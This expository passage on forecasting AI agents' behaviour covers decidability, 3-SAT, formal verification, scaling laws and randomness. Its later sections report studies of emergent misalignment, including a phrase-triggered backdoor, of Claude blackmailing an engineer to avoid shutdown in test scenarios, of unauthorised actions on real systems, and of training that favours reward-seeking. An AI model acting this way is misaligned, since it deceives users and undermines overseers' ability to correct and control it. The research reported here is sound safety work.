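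The theorem concerns methods that must work for *every* program, so it doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent will never refund more than \$500. The proof is easy if the agent's only refund tool rejects larger amounts. Whether an agent will issue such a refund within 50 steps is decidable in principle, since one could try all the sequences, and the only obstacle is how many there are. People prove things about particular programs without running them, and running a program for a while doesn't show what it will *always* do. So Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian go too far when they write, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, that theory limits anyone's ability to verify that a piece of code will always behave well "unless we execute the code".

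Wolpert, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, proves a limit on physical prediction that doesn't depend on infinite systems, chaos or slow hardware. No computer can correctly predict the future of every system outside itself before it happens, even when given each system's state. This holds even for a computer that is infinitely fast or has the right answer among its inputs. Wolpert compares the proof to the liar's paradox. Roughly, if two computers could each predict everything outside themselves, one could be set to output the opposite of what the other predicts for it. The result guarantees that every computer will fail to predict some outside system, but it doesn't show that this system is an ordinary one, such as a customer-service desk.

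Yampolskiy's own proof concerns AI smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict all of its decisions, he argues, the person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works for an unaided person who has to predict every decision in time to act on it, but it is less convincing for a person with tools. Someone with an exact copy of a chess program, including its random numbers, can predict each of its moves by running the copy, even if they are a poor player. The proof also doesn't rule out predicting many of the decisions, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

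### Predicting that a better player will win

A forecaster can predict what a more capable system will try to achieve without knowing what it will do. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not predict its moves, but Yampolskiy points out that they could predict that it would try to win. As a program gets more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its actions and more sure of their result, which writers on AI call "Vingean uncertainty" after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

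Chess ratings put numbers on this. In the Elo system, a player who is $D$ points ahead should score on average

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula contains nothing about openings or endgames. It also gives 0.5 when $D$ is zero, so the argument is no help with evenly matched players, such as the firm's agents and equally good agents bargaining for customers.

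A large lead makes the result predictable only if the forecaster knows what the system is trying to achieve, the goal is attainable, and the lead is in the activity that decides the result. Chess meets these conditions unusually well because the rules define winning and nothing outside the board can change the result.

The forecast must also be about the goal itself. Suppose the firm rewards its agents for closing cases, and they are very good at it. The manager can expect a high closure rate, but an agent might close a case by solving the problem, giving a refund, or tiring the customer out. These methods have very different effects on complaints. Yampolskiy says more generally that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world and that most of them have bad side effects. Forecasting side effects therefore still requires predicting the agents' moves.

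### Many possibilities, easy questions

Each of a week's 10,000 conversations may or may not lead to a complaint, which allows $2^{10{,}000}$ possible patterns, but the total number of complaints is easy to forecast if the conversations are independent. It may be much harder to forecast whether the supplier of the underlying model will withdraw it next year, even though there are only two possible outcomes.

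A question about a very large number of possibilities can still be easy to answer, as a well-studied problem in computer science shows. A logic formula with $n$ variables, each true or false, has $2^n$ possible assignments. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether any of them makes the whole formula true. In 2-SAT, the formula is a list of conditions of the form "$a$ or $b$", where either part may be negated. Each condition means that if $a$ is false then $b$ must be true, so a program can follow these implications and look for a contradiction. An ordinary computer can solve a 2-SAT problem with a thousand variables almost at once, even though there are about $10^{301}$ assignments.

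In 3-SAT each condition has three parts, and this method fails because ruling out one part still leaves a choice between two others. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. Computer scientists call this the Exponential Time Hypothesis and have proved many other results by assuming it.

In October 2026 two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each released an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). According to Anthropic's paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and the proof has also been written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Researchers soon found simpler proofs. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes an 18-page proof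 by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively but credit themselves with the main ideas.

The number of steps in the new algorithms is about

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The factor that multiplies $n$ in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the total eventually falls below $2^{cn}$ for any fixed $c > 0$. The algorithms even count the assignments that work, without checking all $2^n$ possible assignments. Anthropic's algorithm turns the count into a very large sum over groups of variables, then rewrites that sum as a combination of positive and negative terms that take less computation to evaluate. It then merges groups and repeats the process on the smaller problem.

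The saving grows very slowly with the number of variables. Taking logarithms to base 2 and setting the hidden constant to 1, the factor is still 0.97 for a million variables and falls to 0.13 only at $2^{10{,}000}$ variables. The real constants delay the saving further. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that, even after Majdoddin's improvements, Anthropic's method overtakes the best older ones on general 3-SAT only at about $2^{8.6 \text{ billion}}$ variables. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every assignment on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. So this discovery will not help any firm schedule its staff faster.

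The theoretical effects are limited too. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm doesn't help with the Traveling Salesman problem, because converting that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best algorithms for it still take roughly $2^n$ steps. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 can replace the refuted one in many proofs. That hypothesis would rule out, for instance, an algorithm that takes $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps, and the new algorithms are much slower than that.

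The problem has $2^n$ possible assignments, but people only assumed that solving it must take exponential time. They were guessing that nobody would ever find a faster method, and that guess lasted 27 years. A manager who says that nobody could forecast complaints because there are $10^{1000}$ courses is making a similar guess, with less support.

### Ways to avoid listing every course

Abstraction reduces the count by merging courses whose differences don't matter. Suppose the manager sorts the 100 tools into four kinds and describes a customer's case by one of 1,000 conditions, such as "refund refused once". Fifty steps still allow $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, sequences. But if what happens next depends only on the present condition, the manager can ignore how the case got there. A program can start with the probability of each condition and update these probabilities at each step for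 the four kinds of action. If each action leads to one known condition, this takes $50 \times 1{,}000 \times 4 = 200{,}000$ updates and gives the exact probability of every final condition.

The method has two weaknesses. If ten agents' cases affect one another, the program has to track $1{,}000^{10} = 10^{30}$ combinations of conditions. The merged courses must also be alike in whatever affects the outcome, and they may not be. For example, a customer whose last three cases went badly may complain sooner than the present condition suggests.

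Testers often settle for covering every small combination of settings, such as every pair. If the desk has 35 on/off settings, it has about 34 billion configurations, but eight tests can cover all four on/off combinations of every pair. In one test, everything is off. Each setting is on in a different set of four of the other seven tests, which is possible because there are exactly 35 ways to choose four tests from seven. Any two of these sets overlap, so both settings in a pair are on together at least once. The sets are the same size but differ, so each setting is also on at least once while the other is off.

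These eight tests will catch any fault that depends on one or two settings, provided the fault appears every time those settings occur. They may miss a fault that needs three particular settings at once. Testers who worry about that can cover all triples, which takes more tests.

Random sampling doesn't try to cover anything. The manager runs a simulator $N$ times and takes the share of runs $\hat p$ in which some event occurs as an estimate of its true chance $p$. If the runs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives

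$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The manager needs at most 18,445 runs to be within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The number of possible courses doesn't appear in the formula, so this is enough whether there are a thousand courses or $10^{1000}$.

Sampling is much weaker for rare events. If an event never happens in $N$ runs, its probability could still be as high as about $3/N$ at 95% confidence. After 18,445 runs of a single conversation without a disastrous reply, such a reply could still occur in up to 1.6 conversations per 10,000, or about 85 a year at this desk. The bound also applies only to conversations like those in the simulator. A customer who tries one phrase after another until an agent complies may find a rare case that random sampling would almost never reach.

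A proof can cover every case, including the rare ones. For example, a program might copy a message into a space 256 characters long, one character at a time. To show that it never writes past the end, engineers need only prove that its position starts inside the space and that no step moves it from inside to outside. Those two facts cover messages of every length. This approach is called formal verification.

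Until recently, formal verification was too slow for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that it used to take years of expert effort, and reports that Claude has now proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a firm that specialises in formal verification. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs to try to make it crash.

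The researchers turned those tests into precise statements to prove. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Claude proved the absence of such crashes for all inputs up to 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. The proofs are about 180 million lines long, and a program called Rocq can check them. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

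This is strong evidence that a definite answer is possible even when the number of cases is huge. But the proofs cover only single-threaded test programs built from the libraries and compiled for RISC-V chips. They mostly concern memory errors, so a library could pass and still return the wrong result. The guarantee also doesn't cover an input of 65 megabytes or a program that uses the library in a way the test didn't.

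Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, explain why making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove this difficulty. A checked proof establishes only that a model of the software meets a written specification, and people still have to choose both. They discuss a case where Claude translated some of Anthropic's code into formal language and produced 16 sets of fixes. They consider the bugs real and the method excellent, but say this work doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. Their employer sells verification services, so it gains if customers think specifications need experts, but their point about what a proof establishes is sound.

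The manager could prove some properties of the ordinary software around the agents. If every refund has to pass through one short program, a proof about that program can guarantee that weekly refunds never exceed a set amount, whichever of the $10^{1000}$ courses the agents take. A similar proof can't limit the number of complaints, because that depends on customers, and nobody can write a specification of what customers will tolerate.

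## Testing the rules used to project forward

A manager who simulates the customer-service desk has to supply rules for how agents and customers behave. Those rules may contain the wrong numbers, leave out something important, or describe behavior that has since changed. Each fault tends to produce a different pattern of forecast errors, so past errors can help the manager identify the fault.

### Bias, failures on new cases and sudden breaks

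Suppose the manager forecasts complaints by multiplying the number of conversations by 2%, but the true rate is 2.4%. With 10,000 conversations a week, the forecast is 200 complaints and the actual average is 240. A steady bias like this suggests that the model is sound but uses a wrong number. To test for it, the manager can fit the model to earlier weeks, forecast later ones, and check whether the errors average out to zero.

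Eight held-out weeks are plenty to detect a bias of 40 if conversations are independent, because the average error then has a standard error of about 5. But if any two conversations in the same week have a correlation of 0.01, the standard error is about 54, and the manager would need more than a year of data to detect the same bias.

A wrong growth rate causes larger forecast errors than a wrong level. If complaints start at 200 and fall by 2% a week, but the manager assumes 1%, the forecast for week 4 is 192 and the actual number is 184. After a year, the forecast is 119 and the actual number is 70. The held-out test should therefore reach as far ahead as the forecast does. This is easy for a 4-week forecast, slow for a 1-year forecast, and impossible for a 10-year forecast involving new agents.

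A model that omits a mechanism may forecast well until that mechanism matters. Suppose the model predicts complaints from waiting times alone, and every customer in the trial wrote in English. It may forecast any held-out week of the trial well and then fail when the firm opens in Brazil. Holding out a whole kind of case is a better test. For example, the manager could fit the model to all product lines except one and then forecast complaints for that one. If a rival model that includes the suspected mechanism does better on the held-out product line, that is decent evidence for the mechanism.

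When a forecasting rule stops holding, its errors suddenly become large after being small for a long time. Testing the rule on held-out data from before the break cannot reveal the problem, but running a second forecast that adapts quickly can limit the damage. For example, a manager could forecast weekly complaints using both the average of the last 52 weeks and last week's count. While the underlying level is stable, with weekly noise of 14 complaints, the average typically misses by about 14 and last week's count by about 20. If the level then jumps from 200 to 300, the 52-week average is still about 80 too low ten weeks later, whereas last week's count has no bias. A manager who runs both will notice when last week's count starts to be more accurate.

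When many new customers arrive at once, a missing mechanism can look like a break in the rule. To tell the two apart, the manager can check the model's forecasts for English-speaking customers, the old kind of case. If those forecasts are still accurate, the rule for these customers hasn't changed.

### What scaling laws predict

For the AI model behind the agents, the most reliable rules are scaling laws, which relate a language model's loss to its size and training data. The loss is the average log penalty on the next token (a word or piece of a word). In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

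$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens of training text. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. They estimated $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$.

The formula was sound, but its numbers were wrong. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from one of the DeepMind graphs and got $E=1.82$, $A=482$, $B=2085$, $\alpha=0.35$ and $\beta=0.37$. For DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, the original and corrected numbers give almost the same loss, about 1.94 and 1.97. But for Chinchilla's computing budget, the original rounded numbers imply that the best ratio is roughly 90 tokens per parameter, while the corrected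 ones imply about 18. A rule can therefore forecast well and still be a bad guide to decisions that depend on numbers the forecasts barely test.

Firms care about how well a system performs tasks, rather than its loss. A smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in the score on a task, because many tasks require a long series of steps to go right. If a task has 50 independent steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task about 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the task about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 61%.

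The evidence on predicting task scores is mixed. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues predicted the accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from small models that took about 1% of the computing power. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tasks, but the average error on four others was 6.9 points. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed existing data on such predictions and found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the set-up, such as measuring loss on a different text, could change the trend completely.

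Most companies follow this first stage of training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and high-scoring behaviour is made more likely. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that a single component of the change in the model's parameters recovers over 99% of the gain in reasoning, and that this component moves along a nearly straight line. Developers may therefore be able to estimate the result of a training run from its early stages. Comparisons between training methods are less dependable. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) showed that the method that ranks best with little data need not rank best with a lot, and that a line of research had reached wrong conclusions as a result.

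All of these results concern how well a model performs a task. Nobody has a comparable law for predicting its other behavior, such as whether it will mislead a customer to close a case. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suspects that researchers lack even the right concepts for describing models, and proposes looking for concepts that match how training changes models.

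### Narrow training with wide effects

Jan Betley was also the first author of a 2025 experiment that exposed a missing mechanism. Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave answers they judged misaligned about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

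One control experiment used the same flawed code, but the user said it was for a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples showed no such change, so the flawed code by itself can't have been the cause. In another version, the assistant wrote flawed code only when the request contained a particular phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

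The effect was smaller on a broader set of questions and on an open model called Qwen. But the result clearly contradicted the usual expectation that training on code would mostly affect code. Before publishing, the team asked other safety researchers to rate how surprising they would find each item on a list of possible findings, and they rated the real ones as highly surprising.

The leading explanation is that a language model learns many characters from its training text, and that training it on quietly sabotaged code makes it act more like a character who would write such code. Researchers at OpenAI later found a pattern inside the model that fits this explanation, and they largely reversed the effect by training on a few hundred good examples. If the explanation is right, good behaviour should spread too. OpenAI has reported that using reinforcement learning to reward traits such as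 honesty in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training domains.

Traits can also pass between models when a company trains a cheap model on the outputs of an expensive one. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with Owain Evans, who led the work on emergent misalignment, says that removing the visibly bad outputs may not be enough to stop this. If the desk's supplier switches to a model made this way, the manager should test it on more than the conversations it was built for.

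### Whether alignment training carries over

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Like a forecasting model with a missing mechanism, it can work on familiar cases but fail on new ones.

Anthropic has studied this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down very similar temptations. This lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also showed the assistant reasoning about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and increasing the amount of this data from about 30 million to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

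Training on just 3 million tokens of quite different conversations, in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, produced the same improvement. It also improved the model's results in a separate automated audit of its behaviour, which training on test-like cases had not done. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A forecast of its behaviour based on the blackmail test alone would have been much too optimistic.

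Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in the earlier safety training, which was almost entirely chat. They think that when the model had tools and a goal, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

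Other work also suggests that text from earlier in training affects a model's later behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the way people discuss AI in a model's original training data affects how well it behaves, and that later training weakens this effect without removing it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical final training and found that they could still adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on just beforehand. So knowing only the last stage of training isn't enough to predict what a model will do.

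Despite these findings, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is not confident that developers know how to make good behaviour carry over. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

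The two statements are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data on older models and highlighted the best, while Lindsey was describing what often happens. Choosing the best of many versions by their score on one test also inflates that score, though the separate audit partly guards against this. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) later reported similar success with a wider range of faults. AI agents devised training fixes for ten faults, such as deception and flattery, and the best fixes also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks already measured all ten faults.

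Real incidents give some support to the gloomier view. In the summer of 2026, Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests for which testers had removed some safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both problems before the incidents, but knowing about them had not been enough to prevent them.

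### A theory of how traits spread

Tests like these describe models that already exist. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that such evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", and Apollo has made studying how training shapes behaviour its first priority. In December it published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common.

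*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same question with an equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970. Let $s(a)$ be 1 if an output $a$ shows some trait and 0 otherwise, and let $w(a)$ be the factor by which a round of training changes the probability of that output. If $T$ is the share of outputs with the trait, then

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[w s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \operatorname{Cov}(w, s).$$

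The second step works because $w$ averages 1. The trait spreads if the outputs that show it gain more probability than the others do.

In an invented example, 10% of a desk agent's replies contain a long apology. Those replies get an average score of 0.7 and the others 0.5, and each round of training raises or lowers the probability of a reply in proportion to its score. After one round, 13.5% of replies contain the apology. If the two averages stay the same, 76% do after ten rounds. The apology may spread only because it is common in replies that solve the customer's problem, and solving the problem is what earns the higher score. A trait that appears in no reply can't spread this way.

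*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports that the equation tracks the spread of traits very closely in a toy model. But the equation is true by construction when each output's trait score is fixed, so the match isn't strong evidence that it works as a forecasting rule. To forecast the rate of apologies next month, the developer also needs to know whether apologies will still be associated with high scores then.

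The framework from Apollo Research makes the riskier prediction that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards. Rough arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose training lasts 100 rounds, each of which multiplies the weight of any strategy that earned reward by 1.1. A habit that works in only one environment starts with a weight of 100, and seeking reward starts with a weight of 1. If all the rounds take place in one environment, both grow equally and the habit keeps its lead. If the developer divides the rounds evenly among ten environments, each with its own habit, each habit grows to only about 260, while seeking reward grows to nearly 14,000. The arithmetic assumes that success in one environment strengthens the general strategy in all the others.

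*Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis from another toy model. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to become dominant. The boundary between runs where it does and runs where it doesn't is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. If real models had such a boundary, developers could estimate in advance whether a training run would cross it.

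Evidence from real models is so far inconsistent. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may not have been varied enough, but a result like this can't easily refute a theory that doesn't specify how much variety is enough. A better test would be to train several copies of one model with different amounts of variety, and to write down the expected order of the results beforehand.

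### Two trends that broke

Forecasters without a theory usually extend a trend. This is often sensible, as the results of the 2022 forecasting tournament suggest, but it would have failed badly on two recent series.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in about six months of 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

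*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, published by AI Impacts, collected conjectures from Wikipedia and found that they had a half-life of about 100 years. For 100 problems, this rule implies about 21 solutions in 34 years, which is consistent with djbinder's count of fewer than 32 up to 2025. For six months it implies 0.35 solutions, which was too low by a factor of about 90 in 2026. Someone who assumed that every year would match the record would have expected two solutions, still too low by a factor of 16.

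Better rules for forecasting were hardly available before the summer of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier interviewed the mathematician Daniel Litt, who said that gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad were a good baseline for what AI could do. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. According to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding all ten took computing worth about \$2,000 at the company's prices. A forecaster could then have assumed that a company might try thousands of problems at that price, and estimated the number of solutions by multiplying the number of attempts by a success rate. In the comments on an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, the article's writer guessed that the rate for the August problems was probably at most 1% to 5%.

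In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, which makes about 234, or 6% of the problems tried. At a success rate of 1% to 5%, the forecaster would have expected 40 to 200, which is too low but far closer than the historical trend. For djbinder's 100 problems, the same rates give only one to five solutions, which is closer than the half-life rule's estimate but still far below 32. Many mathematicians would have guessed lower. One of them, Tim Santens, wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought one of October's results was "complete science fiction".

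The other series is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A forecast of no change would have missed almost all of this rise. Another rule could be drawn from a March 2025 report by METR, a group that evaluates AI. METR found that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months more recently. If a forecaster had assumed that the odds of success on freelance projects would grow at the same pace from 2.5%, the forecast after a year would have been about 8% with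 the slower doubling and 17% with the faster one. The faster version would have come close to the 21% but fallen well short of the leader's score.

The rise looks less abrupt if each project is treated as a series of steps. If a project consisted of 50 independent steps, success on 2.5% of projects would mean an error rate of about 7% per step, and success on 41.3% would mean just under 2%. A forecaster who expected errors per step to halve every six months would have been about right. But nobody had measured errors per step on these projects, and real projects don't divide into 50 equal and independent parts, so this explanation is made in hindsight. Still, it suggests that a very low score is a poor reason to expect slow progress.

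### Popper on predicting discoveries

Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that failures like these can't be wholly avoided. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. So nobody can predict the course of history by those methods, at least where it depends on new knowledge.

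Popper supported the middle premise by arguing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If a mathematician could write out next year's proof today, she would already have the proof. Popper also argued that no predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it would finish the prediction only once it had the results. He extended this argument to a society of predictors that communicate with one another.

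The argument is convincing about the *content* of a discovery, but it depends on who "we" are. A company may already know what the public will learn later. For instance, OpenAI's paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function is dated six days before its release. Some people at OpenAI could have described its content in full before the release, when outsiders could not have predicted it.

Popper's argument doesn't rule out forecasting how many discoveries people will make. Estimating that OpenAI would solve 40 to 200 problems doesn't require knowing any of the proofs, just as an insurer can estimate the number of fires without knowing which houses will burn. For 34 years the half-life rule gave roughly this kind of forecast for mathematics.

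The kind of discovery can be predictable too. Over the past decade, about a quarter of human mathematicians' results had been counterexamples, which refute a general claim with a single case. A forecaster who assumed before the break that AI's results would be similar would have done better than observers who thought AI would mainly find counterexamples, even though the rate of discovery changed enormously. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results. Leech and colleagues give almost the same share, 78 of 372, for the October release.

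Popper accepted that social scientists can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. His argument allows forecasts such as "if a company tries 4,000 problems with this model, it will solve at least 40".

A weaker version of Popper's claim is easier to defend. Some discoveries change the rate of all the others, so a forecaster who can't foresee those discoveries can't reliably foresee the rate. The half-life rule failed because AI companies had found new ways to train models, which were themselves new knowledge. The manager's ten-year forecast has the same weakness, since complaints in 2036 will depend partly on training methods nobody has invented yet. The manager can still give probabilities for faster and slower progress, but the forecast's range has to be much wider than one based on past variation in complaints.

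## Measuring how much is left to chance

Even with the right rules, the manager has to forecast a range of outcomes, because the same agents can treat the same case differently each time. The manager can measure that variation for a single task by running the agents on it many times. Over months and years, the width of the range depends mostly on whether chance events cancel out or build on one another.

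### Where chance enters

Chance enters whenever a language model draws its next token at random. The model gives every possible token a score, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a support agent that can look up an order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. They give these actions scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, respectively. With these scores, the agent looks up the order 64% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 87% of the time at 0.5. Over 10,000 such requests, it would deny about 190 at a temperature of 1 and about 8 at 0.5.

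At temperature zero the program always takes the top-scoring token, but the output can still change depending on how busy the server is. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The order matters because computers round after each addition. To three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Occasionally a rounding difference changes which token has the top score. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which found that varying load is the main reason nearly all such services give inconsistent outputs.

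Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Detent* by changing only the load while models solved 1,319 school mathematics problems. One model's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. For a second model the figures were 484 and 16. Most changes in the text therefore left the final answer the same. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) argue in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that variation matters only if it affects something later steps depend on. At the desk, a change in the wording of an apology usually makes no difference, but a change in a refund from \$20 to \$200 does.

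Chance also affects the model before the firm buys it. Developers start training from random parameter values, shuffle the data, and sometimes switch off random parts of the network at each step. A computer makes these choices using a pseudo-random sequence that starts from a number called a seed. If the supplier trained its model twice with different seeds, it would get two models that behave somewhat differently, but the firm sees only one of them.

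Results also depend on the timing of outside events. An agent that checks a parcel at 9:00 may find it in transit, while one that checks at 9:05 may find it delivered. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed doesn't remove this variation, because a database or web page can still change.

Nearly all of this variation has causes, as a die roll does. The seed determines the draws, and the server load depends on when other people send requests. A manager who has neither the seed nor the server's log should still treat the variation as chance. But if the firm starts logging server load and finds that wrong refunds cluster at busy times, some of what the manager had treated as chance becomes predictable.

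### The same 500 tasks, ten times over

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents vary from run to run. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks that each ask an agent to fix a reported fault in real software, with automated tests to check the result. They tested three models in each of two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results) at two temperatures, and ran the whole benchmark ten times for each combination, for a total of 60,000 task runs.

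Within each of the twelve set-ups, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Scores still varied at temperature zero, where one model, Qwen3-32B, scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. Another, DeepSWE-preview, fell from an average of 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold when the temperature was set to zero, and its scores were no steadier. A manager who chooses temperature zero for consistency may therefore get worse performance from agents without making them more consistent.

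Two runs of the same task typically parted within the first 1% of their text. For DeepSWE-preview in that scaffold, the median point was the 5th token at the normal temperature and the 56th at zero. In one pair of temperature-zero runs, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with a plan to "search for" a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first looked in a single file and ended with a broken fix, while the second looked through a whole directory and solved the task. (How small differences grow like this inside a model is a matter for a later section.)

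This luck matters far more to somebody with only one task than it does to a benchmark score, because much of it averages out over many tasks. If an agent had an independent 34.4% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in its other scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

Two measures describe that person's position. The probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is called pass@k, and the probability that all $k$ succeed is called pass^k. If an agent solved a task in $c$ of $m$ runs, the estimates for that task are

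$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},$$

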